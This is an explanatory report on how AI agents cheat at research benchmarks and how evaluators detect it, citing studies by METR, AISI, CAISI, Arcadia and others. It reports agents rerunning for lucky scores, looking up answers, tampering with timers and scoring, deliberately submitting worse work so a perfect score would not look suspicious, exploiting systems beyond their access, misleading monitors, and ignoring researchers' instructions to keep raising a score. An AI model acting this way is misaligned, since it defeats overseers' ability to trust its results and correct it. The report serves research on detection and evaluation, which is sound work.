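If agents could write good tests, replacing questions that are no longer useful would be much easier. Petri already automates part of this work. People write a short description of the behaviour and a scale for judging it, and an AI model invents the scenarios, which are harder to memorize than a fixed list of questions. In the August study, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the scenarios and judged the answers, and the agents being tested had also used a Claude model to develop their methods. A blind spot shared by these models could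 affect all three steps.

Arcadia Impact asked a team of Claude agents to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and to make it survive later training. The score combined how well the backdoor survived a fixed round of retraining with how well the model kept its general abilities. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the score could no longer show whether their methods were improving. Without being asked, they built harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and produced a result that Arcadia's researchers judged correct and useful.

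Arcadia calls this "by far the most successful" of the runs it describes. A repeat with one fewer agent went similarly, and the agents again decided that the test was too easy and built stronger ones. In two other runs, where the score could still rise, some or all of the agents spent time resubmitting near-identical work to benefit from random variation. Arcadia interprets this to mean that once agents could no longer pursue the task's literal goal, they were free to pursue its intended purpose.

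Another explanation is that this task made it unusually easy to build a harder test. To check whether a behaviour survives retraining, a researcher can retrain the model more aggressively. There is no equally obvious way to build a harder test of whether an essay is persuasive, which was closer to the task in Arcadia's least successful run. One task and one repeat are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

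The agents also had no reason to make their own tests easy, because those tests didn't count toward their official score. If they had, writing a weak test would have been the quickest way to get a high score. A laboratory that wants agents to write tests could keep this separation by having one group write the tests and another try to pass them, without rewarding the writers when the others succeed.

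People would still have to decide what the tests should measure. Arcadia's researchers found that their metrics often failed to measure what they wanted from a run, and an agent will not correct that by building a harder version of the wrong test. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. They suggest a system could turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, but someone would first have to notice the failure.

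## How do AI agents cheat at research, and how often?

Some AI agents find ways to raise their scores without doing the work, even on carefully built tests. The known cases fall into five groups: picking lucky runs, using the test's answers, exploiting shortcuts in the data, tampering with the scoring, and misdescribing the work. Published rates range from under 1 percent to about 80 percent, depending on the model, the task, and the rules for counting cheating.

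### What agents have done

Picking lucky runs is the mildest kind of misconduct, and it was the most common in the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues. Agents reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In April, Wen and colleagues saw a more elaborate version, in which agents trained models with many random seeds and used the one that scored best to train the next generation. They then selected again, so luck contributed more to the final score with each round.

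An agent that can find the answers to a test can score well without solving the problems. In June 2026 the software company Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a benchmark of programming problems. The reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out, as Rogero reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Those successes don't show whether the agent could solve a problem that has no published solution, as a researcher must. In July, OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned.

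Shortcuts in the data can mislead people as well as agents. In one of Wen and colleagues' tasks, a model had to judge whether a piece of code was correct. The researchers had collected the code from several language models so that no single model's style would reveal the answer. One agent learned to sort the solutions by the model that had written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Other agents ran the code, which is a sensible way to check it but bypassed both the weak teacher and the strong student. Their scores therefore didn't show how the teacher could train the student.

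When an AI agent tampers with the scoring, its score no longer reflects its work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* gives an example from June 2025. METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast version of a small program. o3's code looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and interfered with the timing. The code did none of the computation but seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

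Misdescribing the work makes every other kind of cheating harder to find. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues recount a case documented by Anthropic, in which its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct labels for a task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Chen and colleagues also recorded attempts to mislead the AI model that reviewed the agents' proposals. Outside tests, Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions by the research organization Transluce, which found that agents often overstated their success.

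### How often they do it

Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that their agents proposed, or 2.4 percent. Of these, 26 involved lucky re-runs, 10 involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and 8 involved an attempt to mislead the reviewer. Some methods fit more than one group. If re-runs don't count as cheating, the rate drops to about 1 percent (13 to 18 methods).

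The 39 cases include attempts that failed or that the agent abandoned. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a re-run of a method that already worked. But even at 2.4 percent per method, a team of agents that tries 150 methods in a project would cheat three or four times.

Other organizations report cheating rates for different kinds of work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives a rate for long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents hacking exercises, in which they had to find hidden text in a simulated computer system without breaking certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates for individual models.

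Two public rankings compare how often AI models cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched one in December 2026, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports its results. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety publishes the other, CheatBench, which IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes.

| Test | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
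| Anthropic's August study | Share of all methods proposed | 2.4% |
| METR's long tasks | Share of runs that appeared to succeed | At least 16% |
| AISI's hacking exercises | Share of 475 runs per model | Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%; GPT-5.4: 14.1% |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Rate of cheating across 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| CheatBench | Probability of cheating | Claude Opus 5.5: 11%; Grok: 78% |

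These rates can't be compared directly, partly because they are shares of different things. METR's 16 percent is a share of apparent successes. Suppose an agent attempts a hard task 100 times, solves it honestly 20 times, passes by cheating 4 times and fails the other 76. It cheated in 4 percent of its runs but in 17 percent of its apparent successes. If it never solved the task honestly but still cheated in 4 percent of its runs, all of its apparent successes would be cheats.

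Agents also cheat more on some tasks than on others. In METR's 2025 tests, an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks and in about 30 percent of runs on a second set of AI research problems. On one of these problems, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on the research problems because o3 could see the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. The problems may also have been harder.

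Difficulty seems to matter in later tests too. Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Wen and colleagues' agents, tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a METR benchmark in which agents recreate a complex program without seeing its code. AISI set a hacking exercise that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The agent attempting it was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems.

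The studies also define cheating differently. Chen and colleagues include re-running a method in the hope of a lucky result. In its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counted exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallowed, so a re-run would count only if the rules prohibited it. All the rates also depend on how much of the cheating the investigators noticed, and AISI describes its rates as lower bounds.

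Some differences between models may be due to chance. GPT-5.4 cheated in about 67 of AISI's 475 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 60, a gap that would often arise between two models that cheat at the same rate. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The two findings are compatible, because METR used different tasks and AISI's sample is too small to rank these two models.

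Instructions can also affect the rate, though they did not reduce it for o3 in a test by METR. The model planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs on one task. It again planned to cheat in 16 when METR added "Please do not cheat", and in 19 when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Newer models may respond better. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the problem effectively.

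Comparing models within one test is safer. Gray Swan tested models on the same 25 scenarios, and their cheating rates ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 percent, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. One of the newest and most capable models had the lowest rate, so greater capability doesn't necessarily bring more cheating. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan still wants rates very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent with 50 such opportunities a day would cheat two or three times a week.

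### How cheating spoiled the test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR uses tasks of different lengths to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated so often that its time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
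|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating attempts can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 30 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30 percent of the time and its horizon is below 30 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is above 30 hours. If the cheating attempts are excluded, the model succeeds in three of six, or 50 percent, and the horizon is exactly 30 hours.

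The effect is largest for long tasks because METR has so few of them. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for the resulting estimate extends beyond 11,000 hours.

None of the three rules for scoring cheats is clearly right. Counting cheats as failures is correct if the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, but understates its ability if it could have. Counting them as successes overstates its ability if it couldn't have. Leaving them out works only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks, which the evidence on difficulty makes unlikely.

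METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measure of the model's abilities. It relied instead on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. These suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

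METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. So a low rate such as GPT-6.2 Astra's doesn't by itself show whether the model cheats less or hides its cheating better.

### How training can teach a model to cheat

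The leading explanation for cheating is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader, usually a program or another AI model, scores each attempt. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test and nobody notices, training strengthens the exploit just as it would an honest solution. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers began to encounter this problem as they increasingly used reinforcement learning to teach models complex tasks such as software development.

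Rogero describes a real example from before the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later had administrator control of it. The company found out only when the system crashed in early July. OpenAI had been training the models throughout, so the training probably reinforced any exploits that helped them score well.

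Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested one part of this explanation, which is that reinforcement learning makes a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes the grader rewards. They took versions of o3 saved at different points in a single training run, before any safety training, and changed each version's beliefs by training it further on invented documents.

They made two copies of each version. One copy learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, on a task that it couldn't finish without that tool. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise, based on about 300 runs each:

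| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The version from late in training broke its promise about 87 percent of the time even before it read any documents, so reading documents saying that the grader rewards finishing changed little. After reading documents saying that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise almost every time. Its honesty late in training therefore depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to score well.

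Højmark and colleagues checked whether the late version had simply become more obedient to everyone. They set other authorities against each other, for example users against OpenAI's leaders, over harmless differences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model's tendency to follow one of these authorities over the other changed little during training, while its tendency to follow the grader rose. The researchers also tested a different model before and after another group had trained it to cheat on tests. On one feature of coding style, the gap in the grader's favour grew from 33 to 86 points after that training.

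This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader, but it comes from one training run and from models without safety training, so it doesn't show how a released model behaves. It also doesn't measure cheating at research. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, that a model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering a grader at all. And a model that follows its grader closely may behave perfectly as long as it expects the grader to punish cheating.

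*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to examine when training favours pursuing the reward over learning separate habits. It hypothesises that more varied training makes pursuit of the reward more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can help on every kind of task, while a trick that works on one kind is useless on most others. Developers who train on more kinds of tasks to make a model generally capable might therefore also make it more likely to pursue the reward. The result comes from a toy model, so it shows only how this could happen.

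Comparisons between models also suggest that training affects how often they cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a verification step, and linked reinforcement learning to higher rates of cheating. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. But Rogero cites two studies that generally found that stronger models cheated more, each with one model family as an exception, and a third that found they cheated less.

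Some kinds of cheating can arise without reinforcement learning. A system trained on labelled X-rays to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken each image, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals. The rules of a task can also encourage cheating, as when a leaderboard ranks agents by their highest score. Designers can change such a rule, but a habit learned in training will carry over to the next test.

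### How this compares with misconduct by people

US federal policy defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication means making up data or results. Falsification means manipulating equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism means using another person's ideas, results or words without credit. These acts count as misconduct only if the person committed them intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, not through honest error.

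Much of what agents do would fit this definition if a person did it knowingly. Disabling a timer to make a program look fast is falsification, and so is deliberately worsening an answer to hide having seen the correct labels. Presenting a retrieved solution as one's own resembles plagiarism, but programmers routinely look up known fixes, and doing so is a problem only when the task is to solve something new. Shortcuts in data are usually honest errors, since researchers can easily train a system on flawed data without noticing the flaw.

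Human researchers also commonly report lucky re-runs. Machine-learning researchers often train a model with several random seeds, which is good practice if they report all the results. Reporting only the best is usually considered a questionable practice rather than misconduct. Chen and colleagues' leading scores are also the best of many noisy ones, but they disclose this, so readers can allow for it. Picking the best run is more harmful when agents do it, because they can make 150 attempts in the time a person needs for a few.

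Intent is harder to establish for an agent than for a person. After o3 planned the fake fast program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. But on some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted. METR also counted it as reward hacking when agents tried to read answers that they wrongly assumed were stored within reach.

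A result is equally unreliable whether the agent misunderstood the rules or ignored them. The distinction still matters for preventing further cases, because clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding but will do little to stop an agent that already recognizes it is breaking the rules.

There is little direct evidence on whether people would cheat less than agents in the same position. METR pays people to attempt its tasks, with a financial incentive to score well. As of June 2025, it knew of only one case of a person cheating in the way the models did. However, people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR has occasionally caught them using them. It acknowledges that people might behave more like the models without those easier options.

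## How do people find out that an agent has cheated?

Researchers usually start with the score, because they already have it. If a program suddenly runs a thousand times faster than every earlier version, the agent has either made a breakthrough or found a way around the timer. When METR looked for cheating by o3 on a set of AI research problems, its staff picked out the runs with unusually high scores and read them by hand. They found cheating in three groups of problems, so they read every run o3 had made on those problems. This turned up far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and left an ordinary score.

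Searching for high scores catches cheating only when the gain is suspiciously large. An agent that cheats to raise its score from 80 to 84 percent won't stand out. High scores can also be genuine. In the April study by Wen and colleagues, the agents' best method scored far above the human baseline and still worked on new mathematics data.

A high score proves that an agent cheated only when the task has no honest solution. NIST describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built such "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated on them in a majority of cases. This kind of test measures how readily a model cheats, but it can't show whether an agent cheated in a particular experiment.

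### Monitors that read transcripts

Many of METR's other tasks are scored pass or fail, so a successful cheat gets the same score as an honest solution. For these tasks, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read o3's output, point to suspicious steps and estimate how likely it was that o3 had cheated on purpose. METR therefore flagged runs by their high scores on some tasks and by Claude's assessment on others. Both methods raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose which runs a person should review.

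METR also tried both filters on the same runs, made by an older Claude model, to see what each one missed. Both found the same two cases of cheating. The monitor alone found two more, and the score filter alone found one more. Biologists use the overlap between two counts of animals to estimate how many were missed by both, and the same method can be used here. The monitor caught two of the score filter's three cases, so perhaps it catches two-thirds of all cases. If its four cases are two-thirds of the total, there were six, and both filters missed one. Five known cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the true total would be higher if the two filters tend to miss the same runs.

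METR called its monitor crude, and later ones work better. To test them, METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts, and people reviewed 2,690 of these for cheating and other unwanted behaviour. On the reviewed transcripts, the best monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the honest ones. These monitors may do worse in real research, because METR had told the model to misbehave in 1,505 of the runs, often with obvious results, and only 103 runs show reward hacking that nobody had asked for.

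A monitor can read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. On MALT, reading the reasoning did little to help detect reward hacking, because the cheat usually appears in the code. But in another test, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 caught 82 percent of the cheating when it could see the reasoning and 44 percent when it couldn't, with 5 percent false alarms in both cases. AISI found, however, that models often cheated without writing anything about it. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the step in which it cheated.

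AI monitors detect cheating more reliably when they are given more information about the task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had too many transcripts for people to read them all. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three AI models read each transcript and rate, from 1 to 10, their confidence that the agent cheated. An average of 5 or more counts as a detection. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the first versions were deliberately set to flag too much and might, for example, flag every internet search. People then reviewed the flags and tightened the criteria. On hacking puzzles, the monitors became significantly more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution.

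That last improvement is hard to apply to automated research because an open problem has no intended solution to show the monitor. An unexpected method could be a cheat or the discovery the researcher was hoping for.

### How much the flags leave for people to read

Suppose agents cheat in 24 of 1,000 runs, the rate Chen and colleagues found, and a monitor catches 90 percent of the cheating but wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest runs. The monitor would flag about 22 of the 24 cheating runs and about 49 of the 976 honest ones, so about 31 percent of its roughly 70 flags would be correct.

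More than two-thirds of the flags are wrong, even though the monitor seldom makes a mistake on any one run, because honest runs are 40 times as common as cheats. If a person needs half an hour per transcript, reading the flagged transcripts takes 35 hours, about 24 of them spent on honest runs. That is still much less than the 500 hours needed to read all 1,000 transcripts. But to find the last two or three cheats, someone would have to read the 930 transcripts that the monitor didn't flag, which would take another 465 hours.

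When agents cheat less often, people spend more time finding each real case. With 24 cheats in 1,000 runs, people read for about 1.6 hours per confirmed cheat. With only two cheats, the monitor would still flag about 50 honest runs, so people would read for about 14 hours per confirmed cheat.

A laboratory can add a second monitor and decide whether one flag is enough or both must agree. The table assumes that the two monitors are equally good and make their mistakes independently:

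| Rule for sending a run to a person | Flags | Share that are right | Cheats missed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor flags it | 70 | 31% | 2.4 | 35 hours |
| At least one of two monitors flags it | 119 | 20% | 0.2 | 59 hours |
| Both monitors flag it | 22 | 89% | 4.6 | 11 hours |

A laboratory that wants to catch nearly every cheat would choose the second rule, and one with little staff time would choose the third. In practice, monitors built on similar models make many of the same mistakes, so adding a second monitor would change the numbers less than shown here.

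The half-hour is also only an assumption. METR found that a person can easily recognize cheating when the agent describes its strategy, but in other cases the reader has to know the task well and go through the code carefully. In one of METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about a hidden set of tests. A reader who didn't know that those tests were supposed to stay hidden could mistake this for ordinary debugging. METR expects it might one day lose confidence in its own manual reviews.

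How long reviewers spend reading depends partly on how well the rules are written. CAISI had told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a software vulnerability, although it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. When it replaced such rules with more precise ones, its monitors raised fewer false alarms. CAISI also has the monitors give the number of each suspicious message so that a reviewer can go straight to it.

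### Audits of public benchmarks

If the owners of a benchmark keep the transcripts, people can look for cheating long after a result is published. SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real bugs in open-source software, publishes logs for the entries on its leaderboard. Users discovered that agents could search a project's stored history and see how its programmers had later fixed the bug. CAISI explains that the published logs let users assess how this had affected the rankings.

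The model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported score of 81.4 percent, but in 24.4 percent of its runs it had looked for the answer in the project's history. Its corrected score was 76.2 percent. The drop was only 5.2 points, so many of the runs with cheating had probably failed anyway or could have succeeded honestly. An audit therefore has to measure both how often an agent cheated and how much cheating raised its score.

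Evaluators who close one loophole still have to look for others. Poolside, which builds coding models, describes in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* how it removed the project histories from its tests and then reviewed a sample of runs. It found several more kinds of cheating, some of which could not be prevented by changing the benchmark alone. Other popular agents and models used similar tricks.

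CAISI looked for cheating by searching its own old transcripts. In one benchmark, agents have to attack a server through a particular known flaw. GPT-4o was supposed to send a crafted request that would trap the server in an endless loop, but it instead sent an unlimited stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The scoring program checked only whether the server had gone down, so it counted this as a success. Successes of this kind made up 4.8 percent of the logs for that benchmark, and NIST's figures for two other benchmarks add up to about 0.3 percent each.

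People confirmed all of these successful cheats. The monitors flagged many more attempts that failed. On one benchmark, every model tried at least once to guess the hidden text without solving the puzzle, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, the monitors found eight instances of o4-mini editing the test code. The edits had no effect because the scoring system restores the original tests. The number of successful cheats therefore depends on the test's defences as well as on how often agents try.

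### Checking the code before a run and the transcript afterwards

In the August study, Chen and colleagues moved part of the checking to before the experiment. One monitor read the code of each proposed method and approved it only if it used no benchmark data and no training data from the agent itself or from a larger model. Another monitor compared the code with the agent's short paper describing the method. It rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper, or if the paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the run.

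Comparing code with its description catches an agent that misdescribes what its code does. It doesn't catch a shortcut that the agent describes accurately, for instance because the agent doesn't realize it is a shortcut. Approving the code also doesn't prevent an agent from misusing it. An agent can run the same code ten times and keep the best result, and 26 of the 39 cases of cheating in the study were re-runs of this kind.

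Chen and colleagues therefore had a monitor scan the full transcripts after the run. The transcripts were too long for a model to read at once, so the monitor split each one into equal chunks, summarized them, and then summarized the summaries until one was left. Claude Sonnet 5 rated how suspicious each chunk was, from 1 to 5. A 3 could mean that the agent had considered a shortcut and rejected it, and a 4 meant a clear attempt to cheat, even if it failed. The scan covered conduct that code approval can't reveal, such as reading the hidden test data, altering the score files or inventing a result.

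A single chunk rated 4 or higher was enough to flag a transcript. This keeps one bad step from being averaged out over a long, otherwise honest run, but it also increases false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of honest chunks, it will flag about 26 percent of honest transcripts with 30 chunks each. Flagged transcripts therefore need a second reading. In this study, Claude Opus 4.8 read each one in full to decide whether the agent had cheated, and people did not confirm the 39 cases.

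### Running the method again

A researcher who suspects that a score was lucky can rerun the method with fresh random seeds. If luck explains the score, the new runs will average lower. The drop alone doesn't prove misconduct, since the best score from 20 honest, different attempts would also tend to drop when rerun. To show misconduct, the researcher needs the record of submissions, where a long series of near-identical entries is easy to spot.

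A rerun won't expose an agent that has found the answers, because it will score just as well with a new seed. The researcher has to change the conditions instead. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked their access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 percent, according to NIST. Researchers can use this comparison to estimate how much cheating raised the scores without reading transcripts, but some of the drop could come from losing information that the models were allowed to use.

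### Asking the agent

Questioning an agent is quick, but the answers are unreliable. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, and they may have believed this. Researchers can use an admission to decide where to look, but a denial is only weak evidence that the agent did not cheat.

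The research group Arcadia Impact has found it more useful to question agents during a run. In a "check-in", it copies an agent's conversation and asks the copy what it is working on, so the original agent is not interrupted. A judge model then compares the stated goal and the agent's behaviour with what the researcher wanted, and gives a score from 0 (the agent is pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (it is pursuing the intended result).

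Arcadia acknowledges that agents can lie in a check-in. The question can also influence the answer, because an agent asked about its goals may infer that someone disapproves of them. Arcadia has no independent count of the misconduct in its runs, so it can't measure how much of it the check-ins miss. However, check-ins did correct a researcher's judgment of two runs, in opposite directions. In both runs, a team of Claude agents submitted results to a shared leaderboard and could read one another's work.

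In the first run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts. One bundle might combine the colour red, the animal dog and the shape triangle, and a model that had learned it could fill in the shape from the colour and the animal alone. The score was the model's accuracy on held-out data, provided the model remained coherent. The score rose in steady steps throughout the run. The researcher reported that the run had gone well and that all the agents had stayed focused and submitted valuable work.

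The check-in ratings dropped at several points, and Arcadia looked at what the agents had been doing there. One had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the public practice test was "uninformative" and was using the held-out score to guide its changes. A third had concluded that the held-out score was mostly noise, and made more than ten almost identical submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky result.

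Arcadia judged that this cheating was minor and didn't spoil the run as a whole. The copying may not have been cheating, since agents were free to read one another's work. The near-identical submissions are more troubling, because any record they set would look like further progress on the graph. Arcadia suspects researchers miss such things because they already have an idea of how a run went and ask an AI model to search the logs for what they expect to find.

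In the second case, Arcadia gave agents a more open-ended task. They had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude has opinions about AI safety and that researchers in the field adopt them by working with it. An AI judge scored each version of the post. The agents almost immediately worked out how the judge scored and found that its ratings were noisy. All of them ended up repeatedly resubmitting the same text to get a higher score by chance. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed except in wording and sentence order. The researchers stepped in and told the agents to do good science, but the agents prioritized their original instruction to raise the score.

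Arcadia then repeated the task with a different Claude model, running it for 16 hours instead of 6 and without stepping in. The agents again chased the score, and the researcher dismissed the whole run, but the check-ins showed that the agents had done some real work. One agent restarted with an empty memory, stopped resubmitting its rivals' entries and collected data from an online forum for AI safety research. It went back to chasing the score when it lost first place on the leaderboard. Other agents stopped defending their positions for a time and used outside AI models to test the post's claims.

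The task may have encouraged the gaming. Arcadia had told the agents which conclusion to argue for, and suggests they may have inferred from this that misrepresenting the evidence was acceptable.

In both cases, the researcher had judged the team as a whole, although the agents behaved differently from one another and changed over time. A researcher who wants to keep the good parts of a run and discard the rest has to judge it in much smaller pieces, which takes more time even when most of the work is honest.

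### What detection still misses

In the August study, the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating. If it doesn't recognize a certain shortcut as cheating, it could use it as a researcher, approve it as a reviewer and clear it as an investigator. Monitors built on other models would help only to the extent that they recognize cheating that Opus 4.8 misses.

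People can test a monitor on known examples, as AISI did with cases of cheating that its staff had identified by hand. If the monitor flags 18 of 20 such cases, it seems to miss about 10 percent of the kinds of cheating that people already know how to recognize, but it may miss more of other kinds. Transcripts that look honest can also be mislabeled. METR presumed that 8,229 MALT transcripts were harmless without reviewing them, and it estimates that about 6 percent of those labels, or nearly 500, are wrong.

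Human reviewers also need to understand what the agents write. Arcadia reports that agents' language gradually becomes incomprehensible in every long run. Late in one run, an agent announced a result that "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". AI monitors may cope with such language better than people. When METR rewrote the reasoning in MALT to make it shorter, vaguer or a mixture of languages, its monitors did about as well as before. A monitor might therefore be right to flag a run even when no person can follow the transcript well enough to confirm that the agent cheated.

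Investigators often call the rate of cheating they detect a lower bound. That is right for CAISI's figures, because people confirmed every case. The August study's count could be too low or too high. If all 39 cases are real and the scan caught 90 percent of the cheating, the true number is about 43. If it caught only half, the true number is 78, or 4.9 percent of the methods. But Opus 4.8 may have wrongly confirmed some of the 39.

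Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. METR counted every detected cheat as a failure when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, but any successful cheat it missed still counts as a success. AISI says the extra work of checking for cheating already delays its results, while developers release new models ever faster.

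## Why judge a result by its method and not by its score?

In the April study, an agent found a way to do well on the mathematics task without the weak teacher that the study was about. The task was to label solutions to problems as correct or incorrect. According to Wen and colleagues, the agent discovered that the most common answer to a problem is often right. A program can use this by counting the answers and marking a solution as correct only if it gives the most common one.

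Suppose each problem comes with ten solutions, six of which give the same answer. If that answer is right, the program labels all ten solutions correctly. If it is wrong and two of the other four solutions are right, the program labels only two of the ten correctly. When the most common answer is right for 70 percent of problems, 76 percent of the labels are correct. With a teacher at 60 percent and a ceiling of 80 percent, the PGR is 0.8, which looks like most of a solution to the research problem.

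The program would label the same solutions correctly if the teacher had tossed a coin for every label, so its score is no evidence that a strong model can learn from a weak teacher. The teacher represented people overseeing AI systems more capable than themselves. Those people may face questions on which most of the systems make the same mistake, or tasks that have no answers to count.

The study included a second mathematics test, with problems from a well-known American competition, to catch methods that worked only on the first set. High-scoring shortcuts also passed this test, probably because in both sets solvers who get a problem right agree with one another, while those who get it wrong tend to go wrong in different ways. A test on new data exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that data.

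Anyone who reads the program can see that it never uses the teacher's labels. A different test could also have exposed the shortcut, and Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets. Their chat data, for example, has no repeated answers to count. But someone has to think of a dataset on which the shortcut fails, and that is much easier after reading the method.

### What the finished paper leaves out

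The impossible 100 percent accuracy that Sakana's second system reported on noisy data came from a broader set of experiments in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025). The paper tested that system and another open-source one, Agent Laboratory, for four faults that also occur in human research. It used an invented task that neither system could have seen in training. The systems had to develop a program that predicts whether a hidden rule accepts or rejects a sequence of coloured shapes.

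For the noise test, the researchers flipped 20 or 30 percent of the labels, so even a program using the correct rule could score at most 80 or 70 percent. Sakana's system reported scores above these limits in 5 of 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or made-up data, and sometimes did not disclose this in its papers, though it had not looked at the test answers. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper. One of those papers reported 66 percent where the limit was 70, so its score gave no reason for suspicion.

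Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which result to pursue. They took sets of five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and reversed only the test scores. A system that used the test data only for a final check would choose as before. Sakana's system had never chosen the candidate with the worst training results, but after the reversal it chose that candidate 49 percent of the time. The test data had helped select the winner, so the winner's test score was no longer a fair measure of its quality.

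The researchers then asked whether a reviewer could detect each fault. For each one they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and had an AI model judge them with and without the logs and code:

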